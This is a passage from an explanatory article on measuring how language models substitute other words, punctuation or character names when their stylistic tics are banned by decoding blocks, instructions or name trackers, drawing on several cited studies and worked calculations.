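Only one score, for "not X but Y" in essays, falls on the sliding part of the scale. One reason is that many well-known tics are no longer overused in these kinds of text, or never were. "Delve" and "tapestry" have a median of 0 wherever they are scored. The tics that models do overuse usually appear at far more than three times the human rate. Em dashes appear between 1.5 and 16.5 times per 1,000 words, depending on the model, but at most 0.041 times per 1,000 words in any of the four collections of human text.

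Much of a ban's effect would not show on such a scale. A class that fell from twelve times the human rate to four times would still score 100, while a much smaller fall, from three times the human rate to the human rate itself, would take the score from 100 to 0.

The human texts are a further difficulty because none of them responds to the benchmark's prompts. They include emails from the energy company Enron and tweets from when Twitter had a strict character limit. Roongta and colleagues acknowledge that the em dash result may partly reflect the age of these texts and what people typed at the time. They also disclose that they work for Slashy, which sells an AI email program.

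The test for repeated openings needs no list of tics because it compares the first five words across a model's responses to one task, but it counts only exact matches. "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" count as different openings, so a model could score better by alternating between them than by using only one.

This weakness is worse in measures of vocabulary. Roongta and colleagues dropped lexical diversity, which measures how varied a text's vocabulary is, because all 18 models scored higher than the human texts in all four domains. Mistral Large had average diversity but by far the most repetitive openings. An essay that introduces its topics with "delve into", "dive into" and "explore the intricacies of" has a more varied vocabulary than one that uses "delve into" three times, but it is just as tiresome to read.

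EQ-Bench, a group of tests for language models, publishes a Slop Score for creative writing and essays. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the score assigns explicit weights to overused words, contrast constructions and three-word sequences. In general form,

$$S = w_1 W + w_2 C + w_3 T$$

where $W$, $C$ and $T$ are the three measures and the $w$s are their weights. Such a total is convenient for ranking models but can hide a substitution. If a ban on contrasts lowers $C$ and the model emphasises its points with words like "profound" instead, $W$ rises, and the weights determine whether $S$ goes up or down. A study of substitution would have to report the three measures separately. Even then, a substitute only adds to $W$ if it is already on the list of overused words.

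### How often a tic occurs and how often it is unwarranted

Once a class has a boundary, there is more than one way to count it. Wu and colleagues define the incidence of a pattern $p$ as the share of responses that contain it at least once:

$$I_p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in response } i\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it isn't, and $N$ is the number of responses. They recommend a separate figure for each model, language and kind of text. They then add a human judgement, $A_i$, which is 1 if at least one occurrence in the response is unnecessary or inappropriate and 0 otherwise. This gives the contextually unwarranted incidence,

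$$U_p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in response } i\} \, A_i$$

Incidence and unwarranted incidence can lead to different conclusions about a ban. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 essays announce their topic before the ban and that readers find the announcement needless in 240 of them. After the ban, 250 essays announce their topic, but only 100 do so needlessly. Incidence has fallen by 17 per cent and unwarranted incidence by 58 per cent. The number of essays whose announcement helps the reader has risen from 60 to 150, which phrase matching would not reveal.

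For a class, $p$ stands for "any member of the class". An essay with both "delve into" and "dive into" counts only once, so the incidence of the class may be lower than the sum of its members' incidences. Counts of every occurrence can be added across members, which makes them more convenient for comparing what disappeared with what replaced it.

### Class retention and replacement share

Class retention is the rate of the whole class after suppression divided by its rate before. Replacement share is the rise in the other members divided by the fall in the suppressed one. If "delve" were banned, for example, class retention would compare the combined rate of "delve" and its near-synonyms before and after the ban, while replacement share would measure how much of the fall in "delve" was offset by a rise in those near-synonyms.

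| Occurrences per 1,000 responses | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 120 | 0 |
| "dive into" | 30 | 85 |
| "explore the intricacies" | 20 | 45 |
| Whole class | 170 | 130 |

The ban has eliminated "delve", but class retention is 130/170, or 76 per cent, so a reader still meets about three-quarters as many of these phrases as before. "Delve" has fallen by 120, while "dive into" has risen by 55 and "explore the intricacies" by 25, so the replacement share is 80/120, or 67 per cent.

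A human baseline shows how much of the model's overuse the ban removed. If people writing the same kind of text would use these phrases 25 times per 1,000 responses, the model exceeded that rate by 145 before the ban and by 105 after it, so the excess fell by only 28 per cent.

High retention alone doesn't show that anything replaced the banned word. For a complete ban, retention $K$ depends on the replacement share $r$ and on the banned word's original share of the class, $a$:

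$$K = 1 - a(1 - r)$$

In the example, $a$ is 120/170, or 0.71, which again gives 76 per cent. But if "delve" had accounted for only 20 of the 170 phrases and nothing had replaced it, retention would still be 88 per cent, because the other phrases would remain. Retention measures how much of the habit remains for the reader, and the replacement share is the proportion of the gap left by "delve" that the rest of the class has filled.

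### What proportional redistribution predicts

A replacement share of 67 per cent may look like evidence that the model was determined to announce its topic, but a block during generation can produce it by arithmetic alone. If $C$ is again the probability of the whole class and $p_b$ that of the banned word, a block raises the probability of the other members from $C - p_b$ to $(C - p_b)/(1 - p_b)$. Dividing their rise by the fall in the banned word gives

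$$r = \frac{1}{p_b}\left(\frac{C - p_b}{1 - p_b} - (C - p_b)\right) = \frac{C - p_b}{1 - p_b}$$

The predicted replacement share is thus the probability of the remaining words in the class divided by the total probability left after the banned word is removed. With the invented probabilities used earlier, 0.40 for "delve" and 0.35 for its near-synonyms together, the prediction is 0.35/0.60, or 58 per cent.

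These probabilities have to come from the places where the model would write "delve". The totals for all 1,000 responses can't supply them, because most responses contain no sentence of this kind. Dividing the 50 occurrences of the other two phrases by the 880 responses without "delve" would predict a replacement share of 6 per cent, which would make 67 per cent look misleadingly high.

A better estimate comes from the 120 places where the model wrote "delve" without the ban. The researcher returns to each place, blocks the word, lets the model finish the sentence fifty times and counts how often another member of the class appears. The average over the 120 places is the prediction. This method also accounts for phrases of several words and for filters such as min-p, if the settings match those of the main experiment.

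If the predicted retention is also 67 per cent, redistribution is enough to explain the result. If it is 40 per cent, the other 27 points must come from somewhere else, perhaps from later paragraphs in which the model announces its topic after all. If it is 80 per cent, the ban reduced the habit by more than redistribution can explain, which might happen if the ban was an instruction and the model treated it as a request for plainer writing. Readers who are tired of the phrases will care about retention whatever its cause, but only a difference between the predicted and observed figures shows something about the model beyond the probabilities it already had.

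### Designing a sound test

Researchers should write down the members of the class, or the definition that readers will apply, before anyone sees output produced under the ban. Otherwise they may be tempted to add whatever has become more frequent, which inflates the replacement share. It also helps to leave some members off the ban list. If the ban covers "delve into" and "dive into", the rate of "explore the intricacies of" shows whether the ban reduced the tic in general or only the listed phrases.

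Wu and colleagues recommend finding candidate patterns in one sample of text and testing them in another. A word at the top of a list of overused words is usually there partly by chance, so it will tend to be less frequent in the next sample even if nobody bans it. Without a fresh sample, the researcher would attribute that decrease to the ban.

The responses with and without the ban should answer the same prompts and be of similar length. A ban that makes essays a third shorter will reduce the number of tics per essay even if tics are as frequent as before. Measuring tics per 1,000 words helps, though a few extreme responses can still distort an average. In SlopBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the worst score for excessive length because of three replies out of 1,120. Each ran to more than 2,000 words when the prompt asked for 25 to 70.

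Banning any word might change the writing by making a model more careful in general, or more formal. A placebo ban on a neutral word, such as "window", measures this effect. Suppose that in the example above the placebo raises "dive into" from 30 to 40 and doesn't change the counts of the other phrases. Ten of the 80 additional phrases would then have appeared under any ban, and the replacement share attributable to the ban on "delve" would fall from 67 to 58 per cent.

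The last requirement is an estimate of uncertainty. A thousand responses to a hundred prompts are not a thousand independent observations, because some prompts produce the same phrase from almost every model. In SlopBench, 78 per cent of the models began one follow-up email with the same five words, compared with a median of 20 per cent across all tasks. The researcher should therefore resample whole prompts by drawing a hundred at random from the original hundred, with repeats allowed, keeping all the responses to each prompt together, and recalculating retention and replacement share. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results give a range for each figure. When Roongta and colleagues resampled their tasks this way 500 times, the range covered more than one rank for 17 of the 18 models. A replacement share from a few dozen prompts could be just as uncertain.

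## What happens when a model is told not to use a phrase?

Most people who are tired of "delve" can't change a logit or install a sampler, so they write "Do not use the word 'delve'" above their request. The instruction becomes part of the context, the text from which the model predicts each token, so it can change the probability of every token in the answer.

A block doesn't change the ratios between the remaining tokens' probabilities. An instruction $I$ replaces the distribution $p(i \mid c)$, where $c$ is the text so far, with $p(i \mid c, I)$, and no formula connects the two. The last three columns show possible effects of an instruction on the invented probabilities used earlier for the verb that introduces a topic.

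| | No ban | "delve" blocked | Instruction, literal reading | Instruction, broad reading | Instruction backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| "dive" | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| "explore" | 0.15 | 0.250 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| All else | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| The three verbs together | 0.75 | 0.583 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

If the model reads the instruction literally, it swaps one verb for another and announces its topic as often as before, which is worse than the result of a block. If it reads the instruction broadly, it treats "delve" as an example of a style the user dislikes. It may then never begin the sentence "In this essay, we will", whereas a block has no effect until the model reaches the verb. The outcome in the last column is possible because the user has to name the word to forbid it, and having a word in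 the context can make it more likely to appear in the answer.

### The pink elephant problem

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) studied language models that mention a topic they have been told to avoid. They named this failure after people's tendency to think of a pink elephant when told not to. In their example, a developer tells a chatbot for applicants to British universities not to bring up American ones, but it recommends Stanford. They wrote test conversations that lead towards a forbidden topic and generated the last reply with and without the instruction to avoid it. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the topic, directly or indirectly.

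| Replies that mention the topic | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The increase for OpenHermes-7B is small, and the reported margin of error is ±1.3 points. It is clearer that the instruction did not help either OpenHermes model. When a user asked directly about the forbidden topic, these models sometimes answered and then apologised.

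Castricato and colleagues then trained the OpenHermes models on pairs of replies, one that broke such an instruction and a revised one that followed it. The rates fell to 17 and 15 per cent with the instruction but stayed at 34 per cent without it. The test used forbidden topics that had not appeared in training, so the models had evidently learned to follow this kind of instruction.

The judge counted indirect mentions, so a model couldn't pass by paraphrasing the forbidden topic. But the instruction gave the model another topic to talk about, while a user who forbids "delve" rarely suggests a replacement. All four models are also several generations old.

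### Does naming the word make it more likely?

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested single words on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. He collected 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and asked each with and without an instruction not to use that answer. With 16 attempts per question, this gave 40,000 answers under the ban. The model broke the ban in 5 per cent of attempts when the word had a probability below 0.2 without the instruction, and in 44 per cent when that probability was at least 0.8. Rana fitted the curve

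$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability of the word without the ban. At a probability of 0.40, the invented figure for "delve", the curve gives about 14 per cent. That is probably too pessimistic for a tic, since "Paris" has no good alternative and "delve" has many. Individual questions also vary widely around the curve.

Rana tested whether naming the banned word caused the failures by comparing the word's probability with and without the instruction. The instruction raised the probability in 27 per cent of the questions where the model's most likely answer broke the ban, and in 13 per cent of those where it complied. In another 40 per cent of the failures, the instruction lowered the probability noticeably but not enough, and in the rest the probability changed little. Naming a word can therefore make a model more likely to use it, but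 this does not explain most of the failures.

The risk looks greatest for words the model was unlikely to use anyway. In failures where the word's starting probability was below 0.2, the instruction raised that probability by an average of 0.41. This is partly a selection effect, because such a word can hardly become the model's first choice unless its probability rises. There were only 62 such failures in 1,004 questions. Still, a user who lists fifty clichés "just in case" may introduce one that the model would not have written. Rana suggests forbidding a category instead, such as cities in general, but has not tested whether this works better.

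Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a more general rebound. They gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of the forbidden word. In most of the models, this probability was higher soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect. However, any recent mention of a word may make it more probable, so isolating the effect of the ban would have required a comparison prompt that mentioned the word without forbidding it. Several of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, were also base models that had never learned to follow instructions.

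Forbidding a word might also make related words more likely. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, give the example of a model that describes a kitchen without mentioning knives but mentions cutting boards and chopping. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect a concept from the numbers a model computes internally. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes detected a concept more readily when the prompt forbade it than when a matched prompt never mentioned it, even if the model avoided the word in its answer. This is unsurprising when the prompt contains the word, but the effect also appeared when the instruction described the concept without naming it.

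Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that the forbidden concept measurably shaped the text. If the same happens with "delve", an instruction that names it might make the model more likely to write "dive", because the two words share associations. But related words aren't always substitutes, as with "knife" and "cutting board", so similarity in meaning is too loose a measure to identify substitution within a tic class.

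### The same words forbidden and blocked

In the party game Taboo, a player gets others to guess a word by describing it without using certain related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play it with 194 Italian cards. For some descriptions, they listed the forbidden words in the prompt and told the model to avoid them and any others from the same root. For others, they blocked the words during generation, either by masking tokens in advance or by backtracking whenever the model completed a forbidden word.

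Without any ban, Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, produced a valid description for 34.0 per cent of the cards. This rose to 91.2 per cent with the instruction, and to 98.5 and 96.4 per cent with the two kinds of block. The instruction worked better than either block for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that can write out its reasoning before it answers. The model produced valid descriptions for 97.4 per cent of the cards with the instruction, compared with 92.3 and 87.1 per cent with the blocks. When its reasoning was switched off, the figure with the instruction was only 72.2 per cent.

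Nearly all the failures under a block occurred because the model used the word it was supposed to describe, which the prompt had not explicitly ruled out. With the usual related words unavailable, that word was presumably often among the best remaining options.

Candussio and colleagues also tested how easily a model could guess the word from a description, by checking whether the word began with one of the ten tokens the guesser considered most likely. When Gemma both described and guessed, this was true for 17.0 per cent of the cards under the backtracking block and 11.3 per cent under the instruction. When gpt-oss-20b guessed, the figures were 8.8 and 3.6 per cent. Candussio and colleagues think that a block leads to precise paraphrases, while an instruction makes the model overly cautious, so it gives away less.

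If this holds for verbal tics, a block would change only the wording, whereas an instruction would also weaken the thought behind it, and so might cause less substitution. But the difference amounts to 11 cards with one guesser and 10 with the other, and a small model described all of them. Unlike an essayist, a Taboo player also has a reason to stay close to the forbidden meaning.

### Freeburg's em dash experiment

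Em dashes can be tested in longer texts because a program can count them easily and users often forbid them. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, using two prompts. The first contained only the request for an essay. In the second, Freeburg also told the models to write in flowing paragraphs, with no headings, bullet points, bold text or lists. Models usually produce such formatting in markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark it, such as asterisks for bold. Each model wrote about 10,000 words per prompt, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which covered only three topics.

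| Per 1,000 words | Em dashes, essay only | Em dashes, plain prose requested | Markdown features, essay only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
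| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction removed almost all markdown from every model's output. For a human baseline, Freeburg counted em dashes in eight published essays totalling 57,232 words. The average was 3.23 per 1,000 words, but individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 uses em dashes at about 3.3 times the human average, which is still a lower rate than that of one of the human writers.

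Freeburg argues that the em dash is "markdown leaking into prose". In markdown, hyphens introduce list items and rows of hyphens separate sections, so a model learns to treat dashes as boundaries between pieces of text. When a user forbids markdown, the model supposedly marks these boundaries with em dashes, which are also ordinary punctuation. Preference training then strengthens or weakens the habit, depending on the developer.

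Forbidding markdown made em dashes less frequent in eight of the ten models that used them at all. They should have become more frequent if structure had moved from headings and lists into dashes. The other two models showed slight increases, which Freeburg attributes to sampling variation. GPT-5.4 used no markdown even before the ban, yet its em dash frequency fell from 1.43 to 0.29. Models that used more markdown didn't consistently use more em dashes, either. Claude Opus 4.6 used far less markdown than GPT-4o Mini but more than twice as many em dashes.

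The remaining dashes show at most that the habit persisted, which is easy to explain because the instruction doesn't mention dashes. The 98 per cent drop in Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to explain. The model may have interpreted "flowing prose" broadly, as a request for a plainer style in general.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version gives the thesis little support. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version wrote none in 9,241. If both had the same underlying rate, all four would appear in the base model's text by chance about one time in twenty. Even if the difference is real, tuning made em dashes rarer in this model family, so the test can't show how tuning might make them more common in others.

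### An explicit ban on em dashes

In a second experiment, Freeburg added "Do not use em dashes" to the instruction against markdown. Four models wrote essays under all three conditions.

| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown forbidden | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes forbidden | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

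When told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 still puts about four in a 1,000-word essay, slightly more than the human average. Freeburg attributes this to a structural impulse that overrides the instruction. Rana's results suggest a simpler reason, that a ban fails more often when the forbidden token was already very probable. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes at almost the same rate before the ban, and only Claude's rate fell to zero. Models evidently also differ in how well they follow such instructions. Banning another common mark, such as the semicolon, would show whether em dashes are especially resistant.

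In 5,000-word essays on three topics, an explicit ban cut GPT-4.1's em dashes from 14.03 to 6.97 per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6's from 12.91 to zero. GPT-4.1 kept half of its dashes, compared with a third in the shorter essays. Freeburg points out that longer texts need more transitions, but length alone wouldn't raise a rate per 1,000 words. Each dash becomes part of the context, which may make further dashes more likely.

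### What replaced the em dashes?

Freeburg counted only the em dash character. He checked that the Llama models weren't using double hyphens or the shorter en dash instead, but he doesn't report counts of en dashes, hyphens, colons or semicolons for the other models under the ban. Claude's count of zero could therefore mean either that it wrote plainer sentences or that it wrote the same sentences with different punctuation.

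Some models use en dashes instead of em dashes even without a ban. In *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?*, Chambers sent five short prompts to 27 models and found that Claude Opus 4.1 wrote five en dashes and no em dashes. Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar preference, although it used plenty of em dashes in Freeburg's essays. In *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from*, Keleher found that the only dashes Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick used were en dashes with spaces around them. A search for em dashes would have missed this habit in both models, though most readers would not distinguish it from the use of em dashes. The more recent Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote no en dashes in Keleher's test, so a switch to en dashes under a ban would be a change from their normal behaviour.

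A tic class for the em dash would have to include whatever has the same effect. In "The Silk Road carried silk — and the plague", the dash sets off an afterthought. An en dash or a hyphen with spaces would look almost the same to a reader. A comma would keep the afterthought without drawing attention to it, and rewording the sentence as "The Silk Road also carried the plague" would remove the effect. According to a Wikipedia guide to AI writing, quoted by FlowingData, people are more likely to use commas, parentheses, colons or hyphens where models put em dashes. Replacing a dash with a comma can therefore bring the text closer to the human baseline.

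A user in the forum thread *Anthropic's Claude behavioral change* describes Claude replacing em dashes with hyphens, even in new chats without the instruction to avoid em dashes. This is one person's observation, but a proper test should count hyphens used this way, along with en dashes, colons, semicolons and parentheses.

### OpenAI's change of November 2025

ChatGPT used to ignore requests to avoid em dashes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" if users forbid em dashes in their custom instructions, as quoted in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*. Custom instructions are preferences that should apply to all of a user's chats. OpenAI confirmed the change in its own post, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT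 Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*.

Altman's announcement concerns users who ask for the change, and it includes no measurements or indication of what ChatGPT writes instead of em dashes. Freeburg's results for GPT-5.4 are the closest thing to a follow-up, and they agree with the announcement, since the model wrote no em dashes under the explicit ban. But Freeburg put the ban in the prompt and used OpenAI's service for developers, so he didn't test ChatGPT's custom instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote less than one em dash per 1,000 words without any instruction, so the ban had little to suppress.

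The lower starting rate may be deliberate. Chambers quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had added more em dashes because many users liked them, and that there were now too many. This supports Freeburg's view that developers' choices after initial training largely determine the rate, but the habit need not have come from markdown.

### Instructions against a kind of opening

A developer can also ban a whole class of phrases. Many chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. In one such prompt, Anthropic told Claude never to start a reply by describing a question or idea as good, great, fascinating or any other positive adjective. Replacing "Great question" with "Excellent question" would still break this rule.

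The class still has gaps. "You've put your finger on something important" contains a positive adjective but doesn't apply it directly to the question, and the model could move "Great question" to its second sentence. Naming the adjectives also puts them into the context, which carries the risk that Rana found for single words.

According to jsynowiec's *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, Anthropic later dropped the rule. We can't tell from the removal whether the rule had failed or was no longer needed because a newer model had stopped opening with praise. A later rule told the Sonnet models to avoid "genuinely" and "honestly". Because this rule names particular words, a model could follow its wording and still give the same assurance of sincerity with "truly" or "frankly".

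Another rule in *System Prompts*, the page where Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, forbids lists in casual conversation and requires Claude to answer in sentences or paragraphs. A model can't comply by switching from bullet points to numbered lists, because the rule covers every kind of list and specifies what to use instead. In Freeburg's experiment, a similar request for paragraphs removed nearly all markdown, so an instruction can suppress a class of formatting. Praise and reassurance are harder to define in a rule because they have no fixed form.

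Researchers could measure the effect of such rules directly. Anthropic states that updates to its published prompts don't apply to the API, which developers use to send requests to the model. Researchers could therefore send the same questions with and without the rule against praise, and have readers count the compliments anywhere in the replies.

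## What happens when a story-writing model loses its favourite character names?

Substitutes for banned character names are easier to track than substitutes for banned praise or reassurance. If a model calls its heroine Maren instead of the overused Elara, the rest of the story can stay the same. A program can count both names, and nobody has to judge whether the new one serves the same purpose.

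Most characters need a name, so when "Elara" is banned the model nearly always picks another, and class retention stays close to 100 per cent. It is more useful to look at how the model distributes its choices after the ban, because someone who reads fifty stories will tire of "Maren" as quickly as of "Elara" if it appears in all of them, but won't see a pattern if every story uses a different name.

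### The favourites

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as bare as "Write a story". "Elias" appeared in 26.5 per cent of them, "Mara" in 16.7 and "Elara" in 13.1. The favourite was Elias for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Mara for GPT-5.4-Mini and Elara for OLMo 7B. "Elias" occurred about 2,400 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in contemporary English novels. The names are also rare in OLMo 3's training data, which is public. Of the 78,958 stories used in the later stages of its training, only 3,053 contained any of the eleven words most typical of the generated stories, which include the three names as well as "lighthouse" and "clockmaker".

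Whether a name looks dominant depends partly on whether surnames count. In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hundred times to name a character for a novel, a woman living in York. It called all hundred Eleanor but gave them fifteen different surnames, and the most common full name, Eleanor Hartley, made up only half of the answers.

### Measuring concentration

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested what happens when a model loses such favourites. The researchers generated 44,782 stories with 20 models, counting versions of the same model separately if they took images as input or reasoned before answering. Each prompt supplied five pictograms, as an image or a list of words, which the model had to include in the story in a fixed order. Two-fifths of the stories were in English and the rest in Spanish, French and German. Each model wrote about 200 stories under each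 of eight conditions. Another model extracted the characters, and the researchers analysed the 57,878 with proper names, excluding characters like "the detective" and names taken from the pictograms.

The study's main measure, the Slop Ratio, is the probability that two characters picked at random have the same name. If $N$ is the number of named characters and $c_i$ the number who have name $i$,

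$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Suppose that 30 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 70 all have different names. The Slop Ratio is then 870/9,900, or 8.8 per cent. If a ban leads the model to rename all 30 Hemlock, the ratio stays at 8.8 per cent. If the 30 are instead split evenly among ten new names, the ratio falls to 0.6 per cent.

The measure needs no list of bad names. The researchers also split it into two parts. Names given to at least 2 per cent of the characters in a model's ordinary stories count as known, and all others as emergent. Thirty characters named Hemlock would move the whole 8.8 per cent from the known part to the emergent part.

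### A new favourite or many names?

The simplest intervention was an instruction to avoid clichéd names. In another, the prompt banned the model's 20 most frequent names. A two-pass method had the model write the story with placeholders and choose the names afterwards. A fourth method added a reviewer that requested changes when a name had appeared in too many stories. In the remaining conditions, the SlopTracker, a record of names already used, guided the choice. The averages below leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which seldom names its characters.

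| | Share of most common name | Share of top five names | Different names | Emergent part of Slop Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20.9% | 45.5% | 75 | 0.2% |
| Told to avoid clichéd names | 22.8% | 47.7% | 78 | 0.5% |
| 20 names forbidden | 7.9% | 22.7% | 154 | 1.4% |
| Names chosen in a second pass | 10.2% | 25.5% | 209 | 1.1% |
| Reviewer | 5.0% | 16.0% | 129 | 0.8% |
| SlopTracker, moderate penalty | 3.4% | 12.0% | 195 | 0.4% |
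| SlopTracker, strict limit | 2.6% | 9.5% | 206 | 0.4% |

Forbidding 20 names reduced the known part of the Slop Ratio from 7.0 to 0.2 per cent and raised the emergent part from about 0.2 to 1.4 per cent. The researchers call this the balloon effect, since a balloon squeezed in one place bulges in another, and write that the new names concentrate "just as heavily". Their figures support a weaker claim, because the emergent part gained only about 18 per cent of what the known part lost, so most of the old concentration dispersed. The same calculation gives about 9 per cent for the reviewer and 2 per cent for the strict SlopTracker. With the two-pass method, much of the concentration stayed on the old names, and Elara was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models.

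Some models acquired a strong new favourite. With text prompts, Gemma 3 27B's most common name changed from Tiber (68 characters) to Hemlock (44), and Ministral 3 14B's changed from Elias (30) to Veyra (42). But the new favourite appeared at least as often as the old one in only 5 of the 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's changed from Elias (75) to a tie between Zorion and Thalric (19 each).

Different models also used the same replacements. Under the ban, some form of "Zephyr" was among the three most common names in 8 of the 20 models, up from none. Many of the new names were invented. In English, the share of characters whose first name appears in US birth records fell from 52 to 20 per cent. The models may have treated the list as a request for unusual names, although banning 20 names, many of them real, would lower the share anyway.

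Ordinary redistribution could account for a name like Hemlock even if Gemma hardly ever used it before the ban. Suppose that where Gemma usually writes "Tiber", that name has a probability of 0.95 and "Hemlock" 0.03. Hemlock would then appear about three times in a hundred, and blocking Tiber would raise Hemlock's probability to 0.03/0.05, or 60 per cent. Since the ban was an instruction and the study recorded names without their probabilities, it is unclear how many of the new favourites arose through redistribution.

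Bans sometimes made the repetition worse. Llama 3.3 70B used proper names in only 12 per cent of its ordinary stories, but when given a list of forbidden names, it produced 78 characters called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine. The researchers suggest that the list implied that names were important. In the text version of Qwen 3.5 9B, Barnaby rose from the third most common name before the ban, with 10 characters, to the most common under it, with 25. Either the list omitted Barnaby or the instruction backfired.

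The general request to avoid clichéd names raised the Slop Ratio in 13 of 20 models. The average increase of 1.1 percentage points could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the request helped.

### Penalising names already used

The SlopTracker works with the two-pass method. Once the story is written with placeholders, the program asks the model for five alternative sets of names, each with a probability that the model states itself. It then gives every name $n$ the score

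$$s(n) = \max(B(n), R(n))$$

where $B$ is the name's share of characters in the model's ordinary stories and $R$ its share in the current run, which only counts once the run has more than 50 named characters. A set's score $s_i$ is the sum of its names' scores. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability the model stated for set $i$, the program chooses that set with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\hat p_i \, e^{-\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j \hat p_j \, e^{-\lambda s_j}}$$

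and adds the chosen names to the record. The parameter $\lambda$ determines how much past use counts against a name. Take two sets, one with a stated probability of 0.6 and a score of 0.18, and another with a probability of 0.4 and a score of 0. At $\lambda = 0$, the program ignores the record and picks the first set 60 per cent of the time. At $\lambda = 10$, the moderate penalty in the table, it does so 20 per cent of the time, and at $\lambda = 20$ only 4 per cent. The strict version rejects any set containing a name with a score of 2 per cent or more and takes the most probable of the others. If no set passes, it takes the one with the lowest score.

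Most of the improvement came without any penalty. At $\lambda = 0$, the average Slop Ratio fell from 7.3 to 0.8 per cent, and the strict version reduced it further to 0.4 per cent. A model that has to offer five sets of names evidently produces alternatives that it would rarely write if asked for just one.

The record matters more for removing a persistent favourite. When Qwen 3.5 9B wrote 209 stories with $\lambda$ at 0, Elara remained the most common name throughout, at 9 to 12 per cent of characters. With the penalty, Kaelen replaced Elara as the most common name during the run, with only 4 to 6 per cent. In all 19 models, the strict version reduced the share of the name that had been most common at $\lambda = 0$.

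Some of this variety comes from surnames. Under the strict version, Gemini's three most common names were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane, which the Slop Ratio counts as different names. Around 40 per cent of the names chosen with the SlopTracker had more than one part, compared with 3 to 5 per cent in ordinary stories. When the researchers counted only first names, the strict version's Slop Ratio rose from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent, barely better than the reviewer's 1.1. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* is inconsistent about whether the penalty applies to first names or full names, but Gemini's repeated use of Kaelen suggests that changing the surname was sometimes enough to avoid the penalty.

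### Favourites that change between versions

A favourite name can also become less common when a developer releases a new model. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, gave each of nine versions of Claude 30 prompts asking for the biography of a fictional expert. Claude Opus 4 used Elena Vasquez in 30 per cent of its answers and Elena Rodriguez, an earlier favourite, in 16 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 used Vasquez in 66 per cent and Rodriguez in 3 per cent. Vasquez later fell to 6 per cent in Sonnet 4.6 and 10 per cent in Opus 4.7.

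Brzozowski and Chung infer that the developer deliberately suppressed the name, but they have no direct evidence, and another change in training could have had the same effect. Their comparison of single characters also covers only four names, so it wouldn't show a new favourite outside that group. In at least one case, only the surname changed, from Elena Rodriguez to Elena Vasquez.

### Openings and plots

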